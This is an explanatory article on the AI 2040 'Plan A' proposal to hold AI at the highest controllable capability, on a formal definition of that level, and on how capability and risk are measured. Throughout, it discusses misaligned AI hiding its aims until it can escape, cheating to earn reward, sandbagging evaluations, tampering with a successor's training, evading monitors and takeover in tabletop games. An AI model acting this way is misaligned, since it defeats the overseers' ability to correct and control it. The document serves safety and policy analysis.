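# Measuring the maximum controllable level of AI capability, and the risk of misjudging it

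## The proposal to develop AI up to the strongest level that can be controlled

Some people who fear the consequences of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) want its developers to stop. Others want companies to keep making AI systems more capable until they reach the strongest level that people can still control, and then hold them there for as long as necessary. Companies would use these systems above all for research into how to make stronger ones safe. Governments would raise the limit in steps as the research succeeded.

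The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published the fullest version of this proposal in July 2026 as *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview that month, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo called the target a "sweet spot". He argues that AI at about the level of human experts is weak enough that people can probably control it with fairly ordinary techniques, yet strong enough to transform the economy.

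### Basic terms

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, built by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A model's capability is what it can do when it has good prompts and tools and is trying. This is different from its tendencies. For example, a model may be able to break into a computer network but refuse almost every time a user asks it to. The proposal limits capability rather than tendencies because nobody can yet confidently predict how a model will behave in untested situations.

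Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. It can have mundane causes. Kokotajlo gives the example of programming exercises that happen to have no honest solution. A model in training can earn its reward on these only by cheating, so training strengthens the habit of cheating.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrict or shut down an AI system that acts against their intentions. Kokotajlo sees the July 2026 hack of the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a foretaste of this danger. A misaligned system would also need to be capable enough to defeat its safeguards, the technical and organisational measures around a model, such as monitoring, access limits and security, before it could cause loss of control.

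AI R&D automation means using AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces their successors. If AI systems do most of this work, each generation may produce the next one sooner. Forecasters call this an intelligence explosion, and some think it could take AI from roughly human level to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every kind of thinking, within a year or two. Kokotajlo's median estimate for full automation is the end of 2028. On that forecast, companies that carried on without slowing down would pass through the controllable range before anyone had made much use of it.

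### The reasoning

The argument starts from how much research may be needed to avoid the worst outcomes. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, suggests that it might take hundreds or thousands of years at human speed. Kokotajlo doubts that a decade would be enough if only humans did the work. He finds it plausible that a billion human-level AI researchers, thinking a hundred times faster and honestly trying to help, could finish the research in a few years.

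Stronger systems are also better to study, because findings about weak AI may not carry over to the kind that matters. The co-author says that if the world had paused before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, researchers would have had to throw away most of the safety work they did during the pause.

But the help comes with danger. Kokotajlo regards control as a solvable problem that mostly needs effort while a system does only what a human expert could do, because a human expert can then check whether the result is right. Control here means arrangements that prevent harm even if the system is misaligned. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who helped with the plan but speaks for himself, describes some of them: data centres with connections so narrow that a model would need decades to copy itself out, AIs from rival companies that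 monitor one another, and teams that constantly attack the defences to find holes. The writer does not think these measures would contain a true superintelligence.

An engineer can find out how much a beam can bear by loading a few beams until they break. Kokotajlo thinks developers cannot find the limit of control this way because some failures stay hidden. A clever misaligned system may understand its position and conceal its aims until it no longer needs to. By the time the failure became visible, it would be too late to correct. So developers should stop somewhat short of the limit and use the time they gain.

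With more time, companies can also choose slower, safer designs. Today's models do much of their reasoning in written text, which people and other AIs can read. Kokotajlo imagines a design that is five times as efficient but reasons in an unreadable internal code. A company in a race would have to adopt it, but companies under a common limit could agree not to use it and accept the lower efficiency.

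The proposal assumes that AI will become useful for safety research at a lower capability level than the one at which control fails, but nothing guarantees this. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of one of the plan's supplements, describes the minimum level at which developers could begin to hand the work over as AI that can both automate AI R&D and continue technical safety work. The summary calls the explanation of why this is a natural place to stop "pretty fuzzy". A system that can take over safety research can very probably also design its own successors, so the useful and dangerous capability levels are likely to be close together.

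### Plan A

The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists six authors: Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. Their group was already known for *AI 2027*, a forecast that ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. They recommend Plan A but do not predict that it will happen. In their scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen said he wanted the development to take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of one year.

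The story depends on a deal between the United States and China in 2029. Neither side trusts the other, so they jointly take control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them into data centres that the other side's auditors may inspect. According to Astral Codex Ten, the authors think inspectors could find about 98.5% of existing chips. Development stops for about six months while engineers install the monitoring equipment.

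From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models again under a capability ceiling, the limit that the authorities actually set. Both governments raise the ceiling at the same time and rate. Each regulates its own companies, and because frontier research is public, each can see what the other permits.

Under the proposal, AI capability stops rising in the mid-2030s, though Kokotajlo gives the date as the late 2030s in another part of the 80,000 Hours interview. The AI of that time is "top-expert-dominating AI", the proposal's term for AI that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That definition sets only a minimum, but Kokotajlo adds an upper bound by saying that the AI of those years is "not substantially better" than such experts.

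During the hold, the systems do not become more capable, but companies keep making more copies of them. The economy grows so fast that governments cap growth at one doubling a year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. Meanwhile, safety researchers begin with systems that they control but do not trust. They study and retrain them until the AIs are honest for reasons people understand, although nobody can guarantee that honesty in every situation. Vast numbers of these AIs then look for designs whose good behaviour people can prove, or nearly prove. In the scenario they succeed, and superintelligence follows in 2040. Kokotajlo insists that the date is not a commitment and that the hold would continue if the problems remained unsolved.

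The authors' estimates of the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it range from 5% to 20%. A Semafor columnist, though not hostile, thought the plan read "a bit like a fairy tale". According to 80,000 Hours' summary of the interview, Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the plan goes ahead. Multiplying the adoption estimates by the remaining 85% gives a chance of about 4% to 17% that the world adopts such a plan and escapes catastrophe under it. Kokotajlo calls the adoption figures guesses, and overall he thinks people will not solve the problems in time.

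A more cheerful set of numbers comes from the co-author of *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, who gives a "great future" the following odds:

| Course of events | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| Ten years of Plan A, well executed | 95% |
| Ten years of crude limits on computing power, with no exception for safety research | 50% |
| No slowdown | 20% |

The 95% assumes that the ten years go roughly as the authors describe. The same essay reports a colleague's estimate of about a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within its first ten years, and it adds a risk of around 20% that a secret project would overtake the deal. So the table is better evidence of how much the co-author thinks good execution would help than of what would happen.

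### Two ways to misplace the ceiling

The authors expect the limit of control to lie at top-expert level. They believe that, given transparency and enough time, developers can produce convincing safety cases up to about that level. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated use.) If developers cannot produce such cases, they will have to hold AI capability at a lower level, where control does work. One sceptic has replied that developers already passed that lower level when they built the first models that reason at length before they answer.

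The condition changes the point at which governments are told to stop, from top-expert level to the highest level that can be controlled, so somebody has to find out where that level is. The maximum controllable level is the highest capability at which the risk of losing control stays within an agreed bound. Nobody knows this level. Regulators can only estimate it by testing what a system can do and whether the safeguards hold against it, and the ceiling they then set may be too high or too low. Critics already accuse the plan of both errors. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, lists among the most common objections that the plan is still too fast and that it is far too slow.

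If the ceiling is too high, companies may legally build systems that their safeguards cannot contain. Kokotajlo thinks that once governments have adopted the plan, it is most likely to fail because regulators approve dangerous AIs that they sincerely believe are safe. He expects this mistake early in the deal, before regulators have gained expertise and scientists have had time to study the problem. By his account, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who are much more pessimistic about AI, think officials would make the mistake before anyone had built an honest, expert-level AI. In that case, the hold would begin with an AI workforce that only seemed trustworthy, and later research would depend on its work.

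Setting the ceiling too low causes a different kind of harm, most obviously the loss of benefits such as medical advances and economic growth. Kokotajlo thinks this loss would be only partial, because even AI frozen at today's level would change the world over twenty years about as much as the internet did. The loss of safety work matters more in the argument for Plan A. In the discussion of the plan's release, someone on the AI Futures Project side replied that a deal under which capabilities hardly advance, and nobody uses AI heavily for useful work, would yield much less than Plan A. The project still concedes that the rival proposal of a full halt "might even be better".

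The agreement may also lapse before the work is done. Astral Codex Ten points to arms control, where Russia and the United States let their last nuclear treaty expire in 2026 and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If the risk is the same every year, the estimate of a 50% chance of failure in ten years means about 7% a year. A ceiling low enough to add five years to the research would then add a 29% chance that the deal failed during that time. By then the world would probably have far more computing power than when the deal began, so a renewed race would go faster. Plan A therefore includes arrangements to destroy the new data centres if the deal collapses. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* concludes that a slowdown that comes too early, or that governments manage badly, can leave the world worse off than no slowdown, though it still considers even a crude one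 probably better than nothing.

Something like this happened in the AI Futures Project's own tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments, companies and AIs. About ten of the roughly one hundred games began with an American-Chinese agreement similar to Plan A, and these went much better on average than the rest. In one of them, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, the players restricted computing power without being able to see what companies used it for. Because the restriction was so coarse, they kept tightening it until few researchers could work with capable AIs at all, and after a couple of years safety research had made little progress. Then a new administration took office and lifted the limits, companies raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo thinks that games went this way roughly twice. This is weak evidence about what real governments would do, but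 it counts against the assumption that a regulator in doubt can always stay safe by choosing the lower limit.

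## What the maximum controllable level is

Regulators can do harm by setting the ceiling too low or too high, so they need to know exactly what they are estimating. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes something close to this quantity in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025). He distinguishes a developer's "capability frontier", the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, from its "safety range", the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Carlsmith calls this a toy model and adds in a footnote that it works for any standard of safety, such as a fixed probability of failure.

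The formal definition below is this reference's own. It makes that probability explicit and separates what a model can do from what its owners let it do, two things that Carlsmith combines.

### A formal definition

Let *R*(*C*, *S*, *D*) be the probability that people lose control of an AI system within a stated period. It depends on three inputs:

- *C* is the capability profile, meaning how well the system performs at each of many skills, from programming to persuasion.
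- *S* is the set of safeguards.
- *D* is the deployment: the system's permissions, the number of copies and the work that people give them.

Now imagine the series of models that developers would build if they carried on, each more capable overall than the one before. This is the development path, and *C*(*x*) is the capability profile at point *x* along it. People also agree on a bound, ε, for the risk they will accept. The maximum controllable level is the largest *x* for which

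*R*(*C*(*y*), *S*, *D*) ≤ ε for every *y* ≤ *x*.

In words, it is the furthest point that developers can reach without the risk exceeding the bound anywhere on the way.

Someone still has to decide what counts as losing control, and the choice affects the result. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026, says that an AI takeover would probably happen in many steps, each giving the AI a little more power. A late marker, such as the death of more than a billion people, may come long after governments have lost the ability to intervene. The AI Futures Project prefers early markers, such as a chief executive being unable to turn off the company's own data centre, but admits that these are still vague and may be harder to agree on. If the late marker is never reached without first passing the early one, *R* is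 at least as high for the early marker, and the same ε becomes a stricter rule.

According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a threshold should be specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on a model. The threshold "People can no longer shut it down" does not meet that standard unless it specifies who tries to shut the model down, by what means, and how quickly they must succeed.

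*R* is the probability a competent assessor would assign after collecting all the evidence obtainable in advance. It is defined this way because nobody knows beforehand whether a particular model has hidden aims that would lead it to seize an opportunity. Someone who knew everything about the model might put its risk close to 0 or close to 100%. Real assessors collect less evidence than the definition assumes and weigh it imperfectly.

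### The level depends on more than the model

Only one of the three inputs describes the model itself, so the same model can be below the maximum controllable level at one company and above it at another.

The maximum controllable level probably depends on how many copies of a model are running. Suppose that one copy has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a loss of control in a year, and that copies fail independently. Ten thousand copies would then carry a risk of about 1%, and a million copies about 63%. These numbers are invented, and copies are unlikely to fail independently. They share the same training, so a fault in one is probably a fault in all of them, and they may also cooperate. Even so, a million copies would probably be harder to control than one.

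This matters for Plan A, which holds capability constant in the 2030s while companies keep adding copies. If *R* increases with the number of copies, a capability ceiling that was safe at the start may be too high a few years later, unless safeguards improve fast enough to compensate.

Whether a model is controllable also depends on the work it does. A model used as an adviser answers questions, has no passwords, and an engineer decides whether to act on its answers. The same model used as an autonomous researcher may write and run code for days, including code that trains its successor. If it is misaligned, it could tamper with that training so that the successor shares its aims, whereas the adviser would have to persuade an engineer to do this. *R* could easily be below ε for the adviser and above it for the researcher.

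One AI Futures Project proposal relies on this distinction. Companies could use a model for AI R&D only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier, but they could release newer models to the public immediately. This would delay the point at which an AI is capable enough to sabotage research or align the next model to itself.

However, an AI that starts as an adviser may not remain one. In Keep the Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre imagines a chief executive whose AI keeps giving good advice, and asks at what point the human's role shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead". By then the system is running the company in practice, but *D* has not formally changed because the executive still approves every decision. A regulator who classifies deployments by their formal permissions would miss this.

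Developers can also raise the level by taking a different development path that carries less risk at the same capability, for example by agreeing to use slower but safer designs. Carlsmith counts the "hardening" of the wider world as a form of safety progress too, and *S* should include it. If power grid operators repair flaws that an escaped system could exploit, *R* falls even though neither the model nor its owner has changed.

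So the expectation that the limit lies at top-expert level needs to specify which safeguards are in place, how many copies of the AI are running and what kind of work they do.

### One limit or many

A model can be much more capable in some skills than in others, but the definition and Plan A's single ceiling both treat the development path as a line. Two models could both average 60 points out of 100 over ten skills, one scoring 60 in each and the other scoring 56 in nine and 96 in breaking into computer networks. A ceiling on the average would treat them alike. The same problem affects any single score that combines many tests, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

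A ceiling on one score is reliable only if it lies below the score of every dangerous model that developers might produce. If some of those models are specialised, the ceiling may have to be so low that it excludes many harmless models too. For example, a model that scores 96 in network intrusion and 30 in everything else averages less than 37, so a ceiling on the average that excluded it would also exclude a harmless model that scores 40 in every skill.

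Companies already deal with this partly by setting separate thresholds for different capabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, persuasion and autonomy. Each threshold triggers extra safety measures. Separate thresholds catch a model that is dangerous in one area, but they can miss a dangerous combination of abilities. A model might be slightly below the limits for hacking, persuasion and long-term planning, and still be able to escape by combining them.

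Carlsmith says developers should avoid unsafe regions of capability space. He compares AI development to exploring a dark cave with patches of toxic slime. The explorers can stop in front of a patch until they have melted it away, or they can go around it. Regions describe the problem better than a line does, but they are much harder to write into law, because someone would have to map them and the map would differ for every combination of safeguards and uses.

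### Aguirre's limit on a combination

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a different kind of limit, on systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence at levels that match or exceed the best humans. Aguirre describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as this combination, and he thinks it creates the worst dangers. He would allow powerful "tool AI" that lacks at least one of the three properties, as long as its controllability matches its capability.

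Keep the Future Human proposes, in *How to not build AGI*, that developers of systems with all three properties face strict liability, making them responsible for harm even if nobody proves they were careless. In some cases executives would face personal criminal liability. Developers could avoid this regime by showing that a system is weak, narrow or passive. Aguirre's examples are a personal assistant of limited ability, a self-driving car, and a capable general system that cannot do much on its own.

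Separate thresholds restrict a system that exceeds any one limit, whereas Aguirre's strictest rules apply only to a system that exceeds all of them. There is a good argument for his approach when the risk is loss of control. To escape human control, a system probably needs the skill to defeat its safeguards, enough breadth to cope with unfamiliar obstacles, and the freedom to act. If it almost entirely lacks one of these, *R* should be small however much it has of the others. This argument does not apply to misuse, because a human can supply the missing autonomy. Aguirre accepts this in a footnote, writing that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive.

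Autonomy is the weakest part of the scheme, because it depends as much on how a model is deployed as on the model itself. An engineer can turn a passive model into an agent by connecting it to tools and running it in a loop. The breakout time, which is how long a determined group would need to get from permitted to dangerous capability, could therefore be very short. As a backstop, Aguirre adds a cap on computation of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in total for the training and running that go into any output, and 10²⁰ per second. He admits that computation is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. He cites a study which found that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a system that needed nearly a hundred times the permitted computation when the cap was set would fit under it five years later.

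Aguirre's proposal conflicts with Plan A over the most important case, AI that matches top experts at almost everything and does research by itself. Such AI has all three properties. Plan A depends on it to finish the safety work, but Aguirre would not allow it to be built unless its developers could first make a convincing safety case. Both plans require evidence, but they differ on what should happen without it.

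### When risk does not rise steadily

It seems natural to assume that risk grows with capability. Then there is one crossing point, and everything below it is acceptable. But *R* also depends on whether a system would try to escape control. In simplified form,

*R* = *m* × *b*,

where *m* is the probability that the system is misaligned in a way that leads it to make a serious attempt, and *b* is the probability that such an attempt succeeds. With fixed safeguards, *b* should increase with capability. *m* depends on training methods and could go either way.

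Consider three imaginary models and a bound of 1%:

| Model | Chance of a serious attempt (*m*) | Chance that it succeeds (*b*) | Risk (*R*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the weakest | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| B | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| C, the strongest, trained by a better method | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |

Models A and C are within the bound but B is not, so there is no single cut-off. A regulator who looked for the most capable acceptable model would choose C. Under the definition above, the maximum controllable level is at A, because developers who advance step by step would have to pass through B to reach C.

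They might avoid B by perfecting the better training method on models like A and applying it to everything stronger. Plan A's final step to superintelligence rests on a similar hope. But model C's 0.9% is harder to test than model A's 0.5%. Model A stays within the bound largely because its safeguards would stop 95% of attempts, and attack teams can test that. Almost nothing would stop model C, so its safety depends on the estimate that it has only a 1% chance of being misaligned. If the true chance is 5%, *R* is 4.5%. So it makes sense to define the maximum controllable level by the first crossing and treat anything beyond it as a separate decision.

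### How much risk to accept

The bound ε comes from a value judgement, so testing a model cannot determine it. Koessler and colleagues recommend making that judgement first. A company or regulator would set a limit for the likelihood and severity of harm, trace how AI could cause that harm, and find the capabilities at which the risk would exceed the limit. Those capabilities would become the thresholds used in daily decisions. This amounts to choosing ε and solving for *C*. The researchers advise companies to rely mainly on the capability thresholds for now, because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable.

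According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers usually express acceptable risk as capability thresholds. Many also judge marginal risk, the change in risk a model causes compared with a baseline, but they choose different baselines. Traditional safety engineering uses residual risk, the total risk that remains after safeguards, and *R* is a measure of this kind. The distinction matters in a race because a company that uses a rival's equally dangerous model as its baseline can report no marginal risk even when the total risk is intolerable.

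Some companies have not stated any limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one provider a score of 0%, having found no explicit or implicit risk tolerance and no sign that the provider had consulted the public or regulators about one. It suggests expressing the tolerance as an "X% chance of Y amount of" damage. A company that states its limit before testing cannot so easily decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but Koessler and colleagues warn that it will have a stronger incentive to produce low risk estimates.

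Older industries often use two risk limits. In British nuclear safety, the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between such limits, operators must usually keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. For AI, this approach would set one capability level that nobody may exceed and a lower one above which companies must keep adding safeguards.

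Economists have also asked how much risk a society should take for growth. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) imagine a benevolent planner who decides whether to build AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task. A planner with realistic risk aversion may refuse if the risk of extinction cannot fall to zero. The result changes only if extra consumption can keep increasing welfare without limit, because enough wealth could then make up for that risk.

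Taken literally, this would put ε for extinction at zero. The planner can choose a world in which nobody builds the technology, but governments may think their only alternative is an uncontrolled race. Those governments may accept a much larger risk because it is smaller than the risk from the race.

### One per cent a month

The AI Futures Project follows this second line of thought. As an example, its forecasters suppose that AI companies working at full speed would take 1.5 years to get from fully automated coding to top-expert-dominating AI, with a 75% chance of irreversible takeover. They suppose that American regulation could reduce that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, they calculate an average risk of roughly 1% per company per month.

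The arithmetic works if the period is 18 months, which gives three companies a total of 54 company-months. The chance of getting through all of them without a loss of control is 0.99⁵⁴, or about 0.58, so the total risk is about 42%. The months do not have to be independent, as long as each 1% is the chance of losing control in that month if nobody has lost it before. The calculation also assumes that companies rarely fail together. If all three always failed in the same month, the total risk would be about 17%.

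A bigger difficulty is that 18 months is the duration at full speed, and the regulation is supposed to slow things down. The same monthly rate over longer periods gives very different results:

| Duration, with three companies | Total risk at 1% per company per month | Monthly rate per company that would keep the total at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 42% | 0.94% |
| 30 months | 60% | 0.57% |
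| 5 years | 84% | 0.28% |
| 10 years | 97% | 0.14% |

The 30-month row adds the year or so that the forecasters think the United States could gain by acting alone. If the risk stayed at 1% per company per month, the total would pass 75% after about three years and ten months, making the slowdown more dangerous than the race it replaced. Slowing down helps only if it reduces the monthly risk by a larger factor than it extends the period. Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15% chance of catastrophe under Plan A, which over ten years with three companies would allow a risk of only about 0.045% per company per month.

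The 1% is also an average. The forecasters would set the monthly maximum higher, because the early months are probably safer than the later ones. If the maximum were 2% and every company reached it every month, the total risk over 18 months would be 66%. A regulator would therefore need to limit the accumulated risk as well as each month's, and to divide the accumulated limit among the companies again whenever another one reached the frontier.

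### The comparison with aviation

The AI Futures Project itself calls 1% a month "enormously high" in one sense. It compares it with a limit from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which it describes as a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per aircraft flight hour. But the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) applies that limit to each separate failure condition that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

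The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one in a million flight hours and attributed roughly 10% of them to the aircraft's systems. This gave a target of one in ten million flight hours for all severe accidents caused by systems. To avoid adding up every hazard, the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the target, or one in a billion flight hours.

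A risk of 1% a month is about 1.4 in 100,000 per hour, which is some 14,000 times the aviation limit for one failure condition and about 140 times the original target for all of them combined. Company-hours and flight hours are not really equivalent, but the difference in severity makes the contrast greater, because an AI takeover could kill everyone, while an air crash may kill hundreds of people.

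The FAA has kept the Concorde values because service experience has shown that the resulting safety is acceptable, but nobody could confirm a bound on irreversible loss of control of AI in this way. The FAA applies the numbers only to hazards that engineers can treat statistically, and meeting them is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. It found no way to define scenarios with meaningful probabilities for some emergency evacuation equipment, so it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

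AI regulators could adapt another FAA rule without knowing *R* precisely. With very narrow exceptions, the FAA does not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable engineers calculate that failure to be. The AI equivalent would be to refuse any deployment in which the failure of one safeguard would be enough to cause a loss of control.

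## How capability is measured

A regulator who has chosen a limit on risk still has to find out how capable each model is. Capability has no natural unit, so evaluators use stand-ins: the length of the tasks a model can complete, its combined score on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), the computation used to train it, or a written description of something dangerous it might be able to do. A government could define a capability ceiling by any of these, but each ceiling would take effect at a different time and leave companies different ways around it.

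### Time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. A task's length is the time a skilled human needs to complete it. METR introduced this method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time humans typically take to complete tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate.

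METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a suite of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and can be scored automatically. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. For the rest, it relies on estimated times. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, only 5 of the 31 long tasks had measured human times.

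Before testing a model, METR's staff use a small, separate set of tasks to choose the tools and prompts that suit it. This is part of elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The staff then run the model six times on every task and check whether it cheated or ran out of computing budget. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success against the logarithm of task length. One way to write the curve is

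*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

METR also publishes the 80% horizon, which can be far shorter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported both for that model on the original suite: 4 hours 49 minutes at 50%, and 27 minutes at 80%. Those two readings imply a *β* of about 0.58, and the formula then gives the model's expected success at other lengths:

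| Human time for the task | Expected success |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| About 200 hours | 10% |

The first and last rows are extrapolated. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. For control, the low success rates matter more, because a model that could break out of its data centre one time in ten would be extremely dangerous, even though an employee who succeeded that rarely would be useless. A ceiling based on the 80% horizon would therefore suit a buyer of AI labour better than a regulator worried about escape.

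A horizon also averages over very different tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest. The human times come from people new to the task, so a two-hour horizon corresponds roughly to what a new employee could do in two hours. Horizons differ between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

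Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates for the first five models below. The estimate for the last model comes from METR's own tracker.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
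| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025 and has since doubled about every four months. Recent estimates are uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had too few harder ones to find where it would fail. METR calls any reading above 16 hours on this suite unreliable. In November 2026 it published an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

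A ceiling written as a time horizon would be easy to explain but hard to check at the level that matters for Plan A. Suppose top-expert level meant a horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours. That is seven doublings beyond 16 hours, or a little over two years at the recent pace. To test for it, evaluators would need tasks that take experts a year and people to do them.

Doublings of the time horizon also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Beyond 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to the one METR assumes, so the problem distorts measurements of past progress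 more than it affects a capability ceiling set today.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Companies rarely report the same tests for every model, and a score of 60% on a hard benchmark may show more ability than 90% on an easy one. Epoch deals with this much as an examiner would who had to compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

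*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* says how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Software then finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best match all the reported scores at once. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. Epoch fixed them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

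On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an *a* of 0.1, a model at 150 points would score 50% and one at 160 would score 73%. A model at 180 would score 95%, and one at 190 would score 98%. The same ten-point gain adds 23 percentage points in the middle of the range and only 3 near the top, so Epoch has to keep adding harder benchmarks to tell the best models apart.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, passes on a rule of thumb for converting index points into task length. Among the models METR has tested, about five points correspond to a doubling of the 80% time horizon, so one point is worth about 15% more task length. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI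 уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At five points per doubling, the time horizon would double every 4.3 months at Epoch's rate and every 3.7 months at OpenAI's, which agrees well with METR's trend. This agreement is only partly reassuring because both measures depend mostly on problems that a computer can mark.

At this growth rate, an error of two points in an ECI ceiling equals six or seven weeks of progress. Epoch also estimates all the values together, so new benchmark results can shift the scores of old models. A law would therefore do better to set the limit relative to a known model, for example twenty points above GPT-5, than at a fixed score.

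The AI Futures Project suggests a version of the index that focuses on risky skills such as AI R&D and keeps some benchmarks private so that companies cannot train for them. It expects some companies to try sandbagging, or making a model underperform on purpose. To detect this, auditors could train the model further on AI R&D tasks to see whether its scores jump, and use AI systems to search the company's work for signs that it trained the model to do badly.

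They would also need access to unreleased models. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, called AECI, which METR examined during an 11-week investigation inside the company, ending in October 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes the result that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). An earlier estimate, which excluded the newest internal models, was about 1.7.

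In November 2026 OpenAI proposed pacing AI development by a different single number, perplexity, as thezvi reports in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. OpenAI published how this figure had improved over time in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and doesn't require timing people on tasks. But much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and the developer rewards success, and a limit on pretraining perplexity would not restrict that stage.

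### Training compute

Governments have mostly based their rules on the amount of computation used in training, which can be measured without testing the model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's frontier AI law and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set the threshold at 10²⁶. A developer who passes one of these thresholds may keep training but must meet extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents.

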